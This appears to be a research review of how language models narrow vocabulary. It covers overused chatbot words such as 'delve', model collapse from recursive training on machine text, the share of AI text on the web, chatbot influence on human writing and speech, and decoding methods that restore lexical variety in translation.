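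Single-word answers avoid that problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ran 96 prompts that call for a one-word answer 20 times each on versions of several models from each stage of training. It then measured how far their answers were from the usual answers of 105 other models. For Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, the distance fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after instruction tuning, the largest change at any stage. The share of its answers that matched the other models' most common one rose from 23% to 54%. Each model's answers also became less varied as the distance fell. Instruction tuning made this model's answers more like those of other models, so mixing models would recover less vocabulary.

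These tests are artificial, since people seldom ask a chatbot for one word. The evidence from ordinary text is less clear. Gude and colleagues found less variety of word classes in tuned models than in older base models, but they had also changed the prompts.

### Where "delve" comes from

Chatbots are known to favour certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the source by comparing the base and tuned versions of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They gave each version the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had it write the rest. The table shows some of the words whose use increased most.

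| Word | Uses per million words, base model | Uses per million words, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The tuned model used "nuanced" over 8,000% more often than the base model. That figure is imprecise because the word was so rare in the base model's text, but the increase was clearly large. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real endings. The 814 included 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of chatbots. Overuse therefore arises largely during tuning, at least in this model. A few words made the list because of subject matter. "Radar", for example, is there because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept to the topic.

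The comparison cannot separate the effects of preference training and instruction tuning, because the tuned Llama had both. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the more likely cause, and they tested whether raters like the suspect words. They had the tuned model write many versions of 50 abstracts, removed versions with notorious words such as "realm", and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more of the suspect words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In the 4,039 judgements that remained after they excluded careless participants, raters chose the version with more suspect words 52.4% of the time.

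Under the usual reward model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. If a starting model wrote both versions equally often, preference training would raise the favoured version's share to 72% at β = 0.1 and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.01. Training could therefore turn a preference too small for any single rater to notice into a strong tendency in the model's output. The two versions differed in several words, so the effect on any one word would be smaller.

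The experiment also contains evidence against this explanation. In pairs where the version with more suspect words included "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. "Nuanced" increased more than any other word in the tuned model, yet these raters seem to have disliked it. Juzek and Ward suggest that it may have stood out, as "delve" now does. People who rated texts before chatbots made such words notorious may have reacted differently.

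Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), examined 21 overused words, and its model tests were consistent with a role for preference training. Later papers disagree about how much it established. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says it found preference training to be the most likely origin. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which extends the explanation to chatbots' habit of correcting a phrase they have just written, says it found no evidence against the model's architecture, decoding or raw training data as such, but left the cause open. This more cautious reading fits the evidence better.

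Instruction tuning remains a serious alternative to preference training as an explanation for overused words. Juzek and Ward set it aside because nobody had shown that it contributes to overuse, but later results on single-word answers make that harder to defend. When asked to pick a word, the base version of Olmo 3.1 never wrote "serendipity" in 199 answers. *The One-Word Census* identifies a possible source of the word in the instruction-tuning examples, where a simulated random-word tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. Olmo 3's instruction data also include answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a newer model can learn an older chatbot's overused words without any feedback from raters.

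Reward models may also introduce word preferences of their own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the single subword units that reward models score highest. These include "Wonder" and "sonder" for a model built on Google's Gemma, and "LOVE" and "imagination" for one built on Llama. Such differences suggest that some of a chatbot's word preferences come from the reward model rather than from human raters.

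It is also unclear why human raters would favour these words. Juzek and Ward mention that raters tend to be young, and that most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Some writers suspect that the words are more common in the English used where raters live, but follow-up work has not confirmed this. Alternatively, raters who skim unfamiliar text may take formal words as a sign of quality, in which case any hurried group would prefer them.

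Evidence from other languages does not yet decide between these explanations. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news texts with human writing in 34 languages and found that the model overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of them. If most tuning data are in English, a model might carry the words it overuses in English into other languages. It might also have learned to write formally in every language, and formal news writing often uses such a verb.

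## Does the loss grow when models are trained on machine text?

The loss grows when each new model learns only from the previous model's output. When developers add machine text to human text instead, overall performance declines much less, but few experiments have checked whether the models still produce rare words.

In 2019, Vanmassenhove and colleagues also tested the effect of training translation systems on machine text. They trained systems to translate French and Spanish into English, and used them to translate the French and Spanish halves of the training data. They then trained new systems to translate this machine-made English into the original French and Spanish. Developers often add such "back-translated" pairs when they have too few human ones.

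The neural systems' English had a much smaller vocabulary than the human English. For the Spanish pair, the human English had 113,692 types, the Transformer's had 40,629, and the recurrent network's had 27,349. The statistical system's English had 118,362, more than the human text. The paper describes the statistical system's vocabulary as smaller, but that is true only for the French pair. The extra types in the Spanish pair may be Spanish words that the system copied without translating.

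The researchers then had the first systems and the new ones translate the original human-written English. The table gives the number of types per 1,000 tokens in the output.

| System | Training sentences, first system | Training sentences, new system | Unseen sentences, first system | Unseen sentences, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, recurrent network | 0.87 | 0.88 | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| French, statistical | 2.64 | 2.75 | 4.80 | 5.13 |
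| French, Transformer | 1.09 | 1.02 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| Spanish, recurrent network | 0.94 | 0.98 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Spanish, statistical | 3.12 | 3.22 | 5.92 | 6.19 |
| Spanish, Transformer | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.04 | 3.15 |

On unseen sentences, all six new systems used slightly more distinct words than the first systems. On the training sentences, only the two Transformers used fewer, by 7% and 5%. The study therefore does not show a steady loss of lexical diversity.

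This is less surprising than it looks, because the new systems still learned to write French and Spanish from human text. Poor English on the source side doesn't remove any French words from the training data. Distillation, which puts machine text on the target side, did reduce student models' use of rare words. The study also covers only one extra round of training, so it doesn't test whether a loss would build up over more rounds.

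### How rare words disappear

Researchers call the damage from repeated training on machine text "model collapse". Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe an early stage, in which models lose rare events, and a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. The early stage happens even to a perfect model:

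1. A corpus of N tokens contains a certain word once.
2. The model learns exactly that rate, 1/N, and writes a new corpus of N tokens by plain sampling.
3. The chance that the word never comes up is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%.
4. If it doesn't come up, the next model, which sees only the new corpus, gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.

A word may also become more common by chance, but a word that disappears never returns, so the vocabulary can only shrink. If the process ran long enough, only one word would remain.

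Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. A rare word that occurs λ times in the original corpus survives *k* rounds with a probability of about

1 − exp(−λ × g_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_k = 1 − exp(−g_(k−1))

The table gives the results of this formula for four words.

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
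|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% | 58% | 9% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% | 32% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

The time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues also tested the formula on simple models that predict words from counts of word sequences. With a million tokens per round, the formula closely matched the number of types that survived.

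Real systems lose words much faster than chance alone would remove them. Chance removes at most 37% of types in one round, and only if every type occurs just once. The 2019 Transformer dropped 70% of the rare French types in a single pass. The Transformer in the 2021 study dropped "présidentes", which occurs eight times in the human text, although chance would remove such a word only about once in 3,000 cases. Most of the loss must therefore come from imperfect learning and decoding, which both reduce diversity every time.

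In the invented example of "also", sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raised the share of "también" from 60% to 78%. If a second model learned those proportions exactly and sampled at the same temperature, the share would rise to 94%, and a third model would raise it to 99.6%.

### Experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and had it continue each passage. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on these continuations and repeated the process for several generations. The later models predicted real text less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

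The experiment is weaker evidence about vocabulary because it measured how well the models predicted text and did not count words. The models also generated their continuations with beam search, which favours common words. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have generated. Such errors can add types to a corpus while correct rare words disappear.

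Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, did count words. They fine-tuned a slightly larger model, OPT-350M, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The first generation trained on human examples, and each of the next five trained only on the previous generation's output. The table gives the TTR as a percentage, calculated on fixed-length texts.

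| Text | Human | Generation 1 | Generation 6 | Loss in the first pass | Further loss by generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 7.36 | 5.99 | 3.66 | 19% | 39% |
| Scientific abstracts | 3.09 | 2.06 | 1.69 | 33% | 18% |
| Stories | 2.23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 62% | 27% |

The type-token ratio (TTR) fell in every generation for all three kinds of text. For abstracts and stories, the first generation lowered it more than the five later generations combined. Guo and colleagues say that diversity declined fastest in stories, but as measured by TTR, the decline after the first generation was steepest in news summaries.

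Decoding probably explains part of this. For summaries, Guo and colleagues used top-p sampling with *p* at 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3, which is close to always taking the most likely word. For stories, they used much looser settings, with *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. Abstracts had settings in between but the smallest later decline, so decoding cannot be the only factor. No run used plain sampling, which would have separated the effect of decoding from that of training.

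They also tried two more realistic versions of the story task. In one, a program discarded the 20% of machine stories with the least acceptable grammar before each round. This made diversity fall faster, probably because such filters tend to keep ordinary wording. In the other, about a fifth of the training data in each round was human stories that no earlier model had seen, which slowed the decline only slightly.

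### Adding machine text instead of replacing human text

In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but on the web, old human text stays available when new machine text appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. After each round, the model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when the new set replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when the new set was added to all the earlier data.

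They also explain the difference with a simple mathematical model in which each round adds some error. With replacement, every round adds the same amount, so the error grows without limit. When data accumulate, round *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64, the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round.

This is good evidence that accumulating data protects a model's average performance, but not that it protects rare words. Like the training loss, the error is an average that rare words hardly affect. The "human" data were also stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a kindergarten reading level, so they had few rare words to lose. In the same paper, image models trained on photographs of faces seemed to lose details such as glasses even when data accumulated, though the generated faces still differed in major ways, such as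 gender.

Rare words could fade in the same way. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million tokens, and every model uses it half as often as its training data do. If each model's output replaces the previous data, the word's rate falls to about 0.01 per million after ten rounds. If each output is instead added to the existing data, in an amount equal to the original human text, the rate after ten rounds is still 3.4 per million. Accumulation slows the loss but does not stop it, because human text makes up a shrinking share of the data.

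Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much of the dispute over collapse is about what the word means. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, an error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

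Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure of future models unlikely, since developers keep their human data and filter what they add. But they expect some rare data to be lost and say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They also say nobody has connected this loss to the difference between replacing earlier data with machine text and adding machine text to it. Schaeffer helped to lead both this paper and the accumulation experiments, so the two are not independent. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated machine text is still worse than one trained on real data alone.

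Developers also deliberately create machine text for training. *Recycling the Web* (2025) had a model rewrite web pages and found that the rewritten pages contained fewer distinct word pairs than good-quality original pages, even after adjusting for length. The paper still suggests mixing the two, because the rewritten pages seem to cover somewhat different content. Mixing would help only if the rewritten pages do not replace the originals.

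### How much of the web is machine text

In the newest estimate, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure comes from running AI-text detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages and correcting for the detectors' errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

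| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Sites that other important sites link to most | 11.6% |
| Sites with the fewest such links | 27.5% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | About 6% |

These figures count pages, so the share of machine-written words could be quite different. For example, a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished counts in full. A developer's training data may also contain less machine text than the web does, because developers can use older archives and prefer well-known sites.

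The estimate probably misses much machine translation. Visokay and colleagues assume that there was very little AI text before 2022 and use pages from that time to estimate the detectors' false alarm rate. If a detector flags pages that Google Translate produced in 2019, the correction counts them as human text. Vanmassenhove, citing a 2024 study by Thompson and colleagues, says that a substantial part of multilingual web text is machine translation, but gives no percentage.

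Even so, the web is far from the conditions that produced the fastest losses in experiments. About three quarters of pages still seem to be free of AI text. The most realistic runs by Guo and colleagues used about four fifths machine text, and their other runs used only machine text after the first generation.

### Is language losing its tail?

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) argues that training models on machine text threatens variety within languages. Models favour whatever is already likely, so rare words and grammatical forms become rarer each time model output returns to the training data. People also drop words, but they keep inventing others. The paper cites a study of digitized books which estimated that the English vocabulary grew by more than 70% in fifty years. Vanmassenhove believes that models reduce variety without replacing it, and that comparisons of single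 texts hide the loss.

The evidence supports parts of this argument. Translation systems lose rare words in a single pass, and the loss grows when models are trained only on other models' output. But the paper gives too little weight to whether machine text replaces human text or is added to it. It says that "présidentes" vanished "under iterative training", although the published counts show that the word was already missing from the output of a Transformer trained on the human text. The 2019 experiment included a second round of training and found almost no further loss. Vanmassenhove acknowledges that the long-term effects are still uncertain and that future kinds of model might avoid some of them.

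The paper's concern for smaller languages is better founded. How long a word takes to disappear depends on its total number of occurrences, so a word with the same relative frequency disappears sooner from a small corpus. A word used once per million tokens occurs 100,000 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and chance alone would take a very long time to remove it. In a language with only five million tokens of text, it occurs five times. If each model learned only from the previous one's output, the word would have a 42% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, even if every model learned the word frequencies in its training text perfectly.

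## Does machine text change how people write and speak?

Some words that chatbots favour have become more common in both speech and writing, and texts become more alike when people revise them with a chatbot. There is no good evidence yet that people are using a smaller range of words.

Machine text could make certain words more common, make people's styles more alike, or shrink their collective vocabulary, and these are separate claims. Suppose ten colleagues write weekly reports. If they all start writing "crucial" more often, one word has become more common. If their reports used to range from plain to ornate and now sound much the same, their styles have converged. Their collective vocabulary shrinks only if words that some of them used to write disappear from all the reports.

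### Translators who correct machine output

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Its main attraction is speed. *Extending CREAMT* (2025) found that even professional literary translators saved a lot of time when they started from a language model's draft.

*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited and from-scratch translations of news and subtitles. The post-edited texts had a lower type-token ratio (TTR) in every dataset and language direction, by 1.2% to 4.8%. Raw machine translation had an even lower TTR, by 2.9% to 10.9%. The post-edited sentences also kept more of the source language's typical order of word classes.

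Two of Toral's three datasets are imperfect tests. In one, professionals did the post-editing but volunteers translated from scratch. In the other, the human translators worked from Czech originals, while the systems worked from translations of them. The third dataset, 1,000 Chinese news sentences translated into English, avoids both problems and shows the largest loss of lexical diversity from post-editing, 4.8%.

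Later studies of neural systems have mostly had similar results. Schumacher (2025), in *Exploration des répercussions de la TA neuronale sur la langue cible*, studied translation students working from English into French in 2018 and 2021. Their post-edited texts, especially those based on DeepL, were less varied and closer to English sentence structure than translations done from scratch. Schumacher also cites a 2022 study by Volkart and Bouillon of press releases commissioned by the European Investment Bank, which found less varied vocabulary in the post-edited ones.

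Research on drafts by language models is only beginning. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5.0 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a simple request for a translation and once with a prompt that also asked for varied wording and natural French structures. Twelve students then post-edited the drafts, six on each. The table gives the scores before editing and the average scores after.

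| Measure | Plain draft | Plain draft, edited | Varied draft | Varied draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.534 | 0.530 |
| TTR in 50-word windows | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.867 |
| Distance from the English sentence structure | 0.437 | 0.462 | 0.494 | 0.477 |

The students barely changed the variety of the vocabulary. The varied draft's TTR was 5.6% higher than the plain draft's before editing and 5.5% higher afterwards. They did change the sentence structure, and the gap on that measure shrank from 13% to 3%, which could be chance. Students who edited the more idiomatic draft also made fewer edits and left more errors uncorrected. The experiment used only one editorial and included no translation from scratch, so it doesn't show whether people who edit GPT-5.0's drafts end up with less variety than people who translate unaided.

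If editors keep the draft's vocabulary, the draft's quality matters a great deal. In *Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, Volkart and Bouillon (2026) compared English–French output from a widely used translation service in 2024 and 2026, and from its neural and language-model versions. The lexical and syntactic diversity of the neural output had not changed. The language model's word choice was slightly more varied, but it still overused certain translations and followed English syntax about as closely as the neural version did.

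Toral warned that heavy use of post-editing could impoverish the target language over time. These studies support the first step of that argument by showing that machine wording survives in texts a human translator has approved. They don't show whether translators who post-edit for years also write differently when they work without a machine.

### Writing with a chatbot

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest study of writing assistants, covering more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. The researchers score each text's "writing complexity" by averaging five measures: TTR, Shannon entropy, Simpson's index, words used only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculate how much the scores vary between texts.

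In an invented example, four writers' texts score 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. After a chatbot revises them, they score 0.50, 0.57, 0.63 and 0.70. The variance falls by more than half, from 0.0125 to 0.0055, while the average rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The texts have become more alike in complexity and, on average, more complex. Neither the variance nor the average measures how many different words the four texts contain together.

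Sourati and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting on 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote them in response to neutral requests, such as to rephrase a text or correct its grammar. The study's headline result, a 21% to 50% fall in variance, comes from these 2,000 originals, not from all 880,000 texts. In the main comparisons, variance fell by 16% to 51% in 11 of 12 combinations of model, request and dataset. It rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, though that could be chance.

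This is good evidence that chatbots make texts more alike when people ask for a general polish, at least with these older models. A less conclusive analysis, which covers most of the other texts, tracked Reddit stories, abstracts and local news month by month. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, but in abstracts it was already declining and then fell faster. Sourati and colleagues also found that the share of machine-written texts predicted later changes in variance for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test looks back 20 months and so fits 41 coefficients to only 62 months of data.

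Most of the five measures also depend on text length, so variance could fall simply because people now write texts of more similar length.

The averages of the complexity measures rose over the same period, while the difference in complexity between texts fell. A press summary, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), incorrectly says that growing use of language models "continued to reduce the complexity of language over time".

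Rewriting also removed clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. Accuracy for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.49. The programs also predicted "older", "male" and "Democrat" too often for rewritten texts.

Models also edit more heavily than people do. In the translation drafts that Marmonier and colleagues studied, human editors changed 52% of the segments, while language models rewrote nearly all of them.

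Researchers disagree about how much of the writer's meaning survives when a model rewrites a text. Sourati and colleagues compared originals with their rewrites, using a language model that places texts of similar meaning close together, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. But Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found significant changes in meaning even when they asked a model only to correct grammar. In their experiment with human writers, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

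AI suggestions can make writers more alike by increasing the variety of words some of them use. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian and American participants wrote essays with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions raised the average TTR of the Indian essays, bringing it closer to the American average, which did not change. This increase fits the earlier finding that recent chatbots vary their words more within an essay than ordinary adults do.

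### Adopted words and pasted words

Most studies of written text can't show whether a writer picked up a word like "delve" from a chatbot or had the chatbot write the sentence. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), for example, found that recent changes in the style of Wikipedia articles largely match the changes models make when they revise such articles. Editors could produce that match either by picking up a chatbot's style or by pasting in its text.

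The same uncertainty affects the broadest study of news, the GPT-4.1 comparison mentioned earlier. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) listed, for each language, the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most when it finished news sentences from 2020 and 2021. On average across languages, these words became 15.1% more common in real news from 2023 and 2024. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people, became 4.5% less common.

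Use of the favoured words rose in 26 languages, including Romanian (88.9%), German (70.8%) and English (25.5%). It fell in eight, most sharply in Persian (33.2%) and Japanese (29.9%). Juzek could not check whether the mix of news sites had changed, and such a shift may explain some of these changes. The average rise is also smaller, at 9.9%, when the list has 50 words instead of 20.

Very little machine text could produce such a rise. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's 100,000 sentence endings and in 16 of the human ones. If one news sentence in a thousand came from a model that used the word this often, the word would become 32% more common even if journalists wrote as before. A model probably overuses "emphasize" less when it writes a whole article than when it finishes half a sentence, so the share of machine text needed is likely to be higher, but it could still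 be small.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, counted 27 words that chatbots favour, including "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial". On English web pages published since ChatGPT's release, the combined rate of these words rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.0 in early 2026. More than a third of such pages showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026. If all other pages still used the words at the 2023 rate, the machine pages would need about 54 uses per 10,000 words, 4.5 times the old rate, to produce the new average. Machine pages could plausibly account for the whole rise, given how strongly models overuse some of these words.

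Most of the rise had happened by early 2024, when the rate was 25.7. Since then, the share of .com pages that Pew's detector flags has grown from 3.8% to 9.4%, while the favoured words have become only slightly more common. Newer models may use them less, or people may have started to avoid them. The amount of machine text on the web is also uncertain, because Pew's detector flagged 10% of all English pages in July 2026, less than a third of the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August.

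AI suggestions seem to shape a text even when the writer doesn't paste them in. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that when an AI assistant suggested text on a topic, the topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after accounting for suggestions the writer had accepted directly. This finding concerns ideas more than vocabulary.

### Chatbot words in speech

Speech is a better place than writing to look for adopted words, because people can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of English podcasts from 2017 to April 2026 in the July 2026 version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which is much larger than the original. They kept 824,634 episodes that had at least two speakers and that a program trained on human ratings judged to be unscripted.

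To identify words that ChatGPT overuses, researchers had several GPT models edit texts from before its release and compared word frequencies before and after editing. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

The harder problem is to estimate how common "delve" would have become without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, which builds that estimate from other words:

1. For each month, calculate the share of episodes that contain "delve".
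2. Choose donor words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Leave out close synonyms, because ChatGPT may have affected them too.
3. Find the weighted average of donor words that best reproduces the monthly figures for "delve" before the release. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
4. Calculate the same weighted average after the release, and compare it with the real figures.

Suppose "delve" occurs in 2% of episodes before the release, and three donor words occur in 3%, 1% and 1%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the donor words' average is also 2%. If that average later rises to 2.1% while "delve" rises to 3%, the estimated effect is an increase of about 43%. The real calculation has to match years of monthly figures.

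The table shows the real results for "delve", as the difference from the synthetic control.

| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | Not reported |

The researchers also applied the method to the donor words, to check that it doesn't produce such effects everywhere. Few of them departed as far from their own estimates as "delve" did in science podcasts (p = 0.01). The evidence is weaker for education (p = 0.06), and the rise in the general sample is small.

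"Delve" later fell below its expected level. This decline came around mid-2024, when the word was becoming notorious as a sign of AI writing and a newer model replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common after its release and eight became less common, but only 13 of the rises and two of the falls were statistically clear.

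The same analysis with earlier, false release dates found almost no rise in these words, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT simply picked up a trend that was already under way. However, the checks for unscripted talk used the middle of each episode, so the counts could still include introductions that hosts read from a chatbot's draft, which tend to use words like "delve".

An experiment with 496 native English speakers avoids this problem. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed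 anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The experiment randomly assigned which synonym each participant encountered, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the participants already knew both words and took the test minutes later, so the experiment shows only that a chatbot can briefly shift someone's choice between familiar words. The podcasts suggest that such shifts can last for months across many speakers, though they can also reverse, as with "delve".

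### Is human vocabulary shrinking?

Yakura and colleagues also found no matching decline in speech for the words that ChatGPT tends to avoid. If favoured words make up a larger share of speech, other words must together make up a smaller share, but the loss may be spread across so many words that none of them disappears. The analysis would probably miss a loss among rare words, because it excluded any word that appeared in fewer than about 20 episodes a month.

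Juzek and Pew each tracked a short list of chosen words, which can't reveal a loss of diversity in the rest of the vocabulary. Juzek says the news results do not mean languages are becoming more similar overall, and cites a 2025 study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more chatbot vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation. A direct test would compare the number of distinct words in equal amounts of unscripted speech from before and after 2022, on similar subjects and from similar numbers of speakers.

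## How can variety be restored, and what does it cost?

Several methods bring the vocabulary of machine text closer to human variety, but in translation most of them lower automatic quality scores, and some of the words they add are wrong. In the few studies that asked people to judge the output, their judgments were more favourable than the scores.

### What to aim for

Restoration should aim for the variety of suitable human text, which is often far below the maximum. *Towards Tailored Recovery of Lexical Diversity in Literary Machine Translation* (Ploeger, Lai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on style which found that Ernest Hemingway uses "said" for 170 of the 184 pieces of direct speech in *The Old Man and the Sea*. A translator who replaced some of these with "remarked" and "yelled" would raise the type-token ratio (TTR) but damage the book's style.

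Ploeger and colleagues also measured lexical diversity in 31 English books and their published Dutch translations. The most varied book had almost twice the MTLD of the least varied. The translations' scores closely followed the originals' (a correlation of 0.95 for MTLD), so a system can use the source text as a guide to how varied its translation should be.

Technical and legal texts often require repetition. A repair manual should use one name for each part, and a lawyer may assume that a different word in a contract has a different meaning.

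### Why scores based on references penalise variety

In the invented "picture" example, a system that writes "imagen", "foto", "fotografía" and "visión" in the human proportions of 50, 30, 15 and 5 agrees with the human 36.5% of the time. Replacing every "visión" with "imagen" raises agreement to 38.75%, replacing "fotografía" as well raises it to 44%, and replacing "foto" too raises it to 50%. Each replaced "visión" adds 0.45 expected matches, each "fotografía" 0.35 and each "foto" 0.20, so replacing the rarest word improves the score most per substitution.

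Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They define accuracy as how close a translation is, on average, to its reference or source, and naturalness as how close the system's whole output is to text first written in the target language. A system is perfectly natural if no observer can reliably tell the two apart. A system that ignored its input and printed random sentences originally written in French would be perfectly natural but useless for translation.

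The proof shows that the best accuracy a system can reach at a given level of naturalness never rises as naturalness increases. For common measures of the distance between two bodies of text, it also shows that the trade-off becomes steeper near the extremes, so a system close to maximum accuracy has to give up a lot of naturalness to become slightly more accurate. A poor system is far from the limit and can improve on both at once. According to Flamich and colleagues, this is why tuning a system to BLEU makes its translations more natural at first and less natural later.

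The proof does not show how large the conflict is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between Spanish and Catalan and stronger between German and Japanese. The conflict also depends on judging naturalness by a standard that is independent of the source language. If the standard were the output of the most accurate system, there would be no conflict.

Sometimes the loss of accuracy is real. "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" specifies that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" omits her gender, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. But writing "foto" for "imagen" may lower the BLEU score without losing any meaning, so a lower score alone doesn't show whether a more varied translation is worse. Scores that compare meanings are better evidence, and human ratings are better still. In the 2024 round of the field's main annual competition, the systems with the best automatic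 scores did not get the best human ratings.

### Sampling many translations and choosing one

Plain sampling brings back most of the variety that beam search removes, but it cost 14 BLEU points in the German–English experiments, partly because it sometimes draws bad units. Researchers can reduce these errors by drawing many candidates and choosing among them. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this in three steps:

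1. Sample *N* translations of the sentence, y₁ to y_N, from the model.
2. Give each candidate *y* its average similarity to the samples, (u(*y*, y₁) + … + u(*y*, y_N)) / N, where u is a measure such as BLEU.
3. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many translations, treats each one as a possible reference, and returns the translation that should score best on average against them. A sample with a nonsensical word resembles few of the others, so the method rarely picks it. Eikema and Aziz, who criticised the search for the single most likely translation, found that an approximate version of the method was competitive with beam search.

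Whether minimum Bayes risk decoding restores variety depends on its similarity measure. Suppose a hundred samples differ only in their word for "also", with "también" in 60, "además" in 30 and "igualmente" in 10. If the measure counts shared words, the method always picks "también", as beam search does. If the measure treats the three words as equivalent, all the samples tie, and choosing among them at random preserves the original proportions. Real measures lie in between, so minimum Bayes risk decoding is mainly a way to avoid errors.

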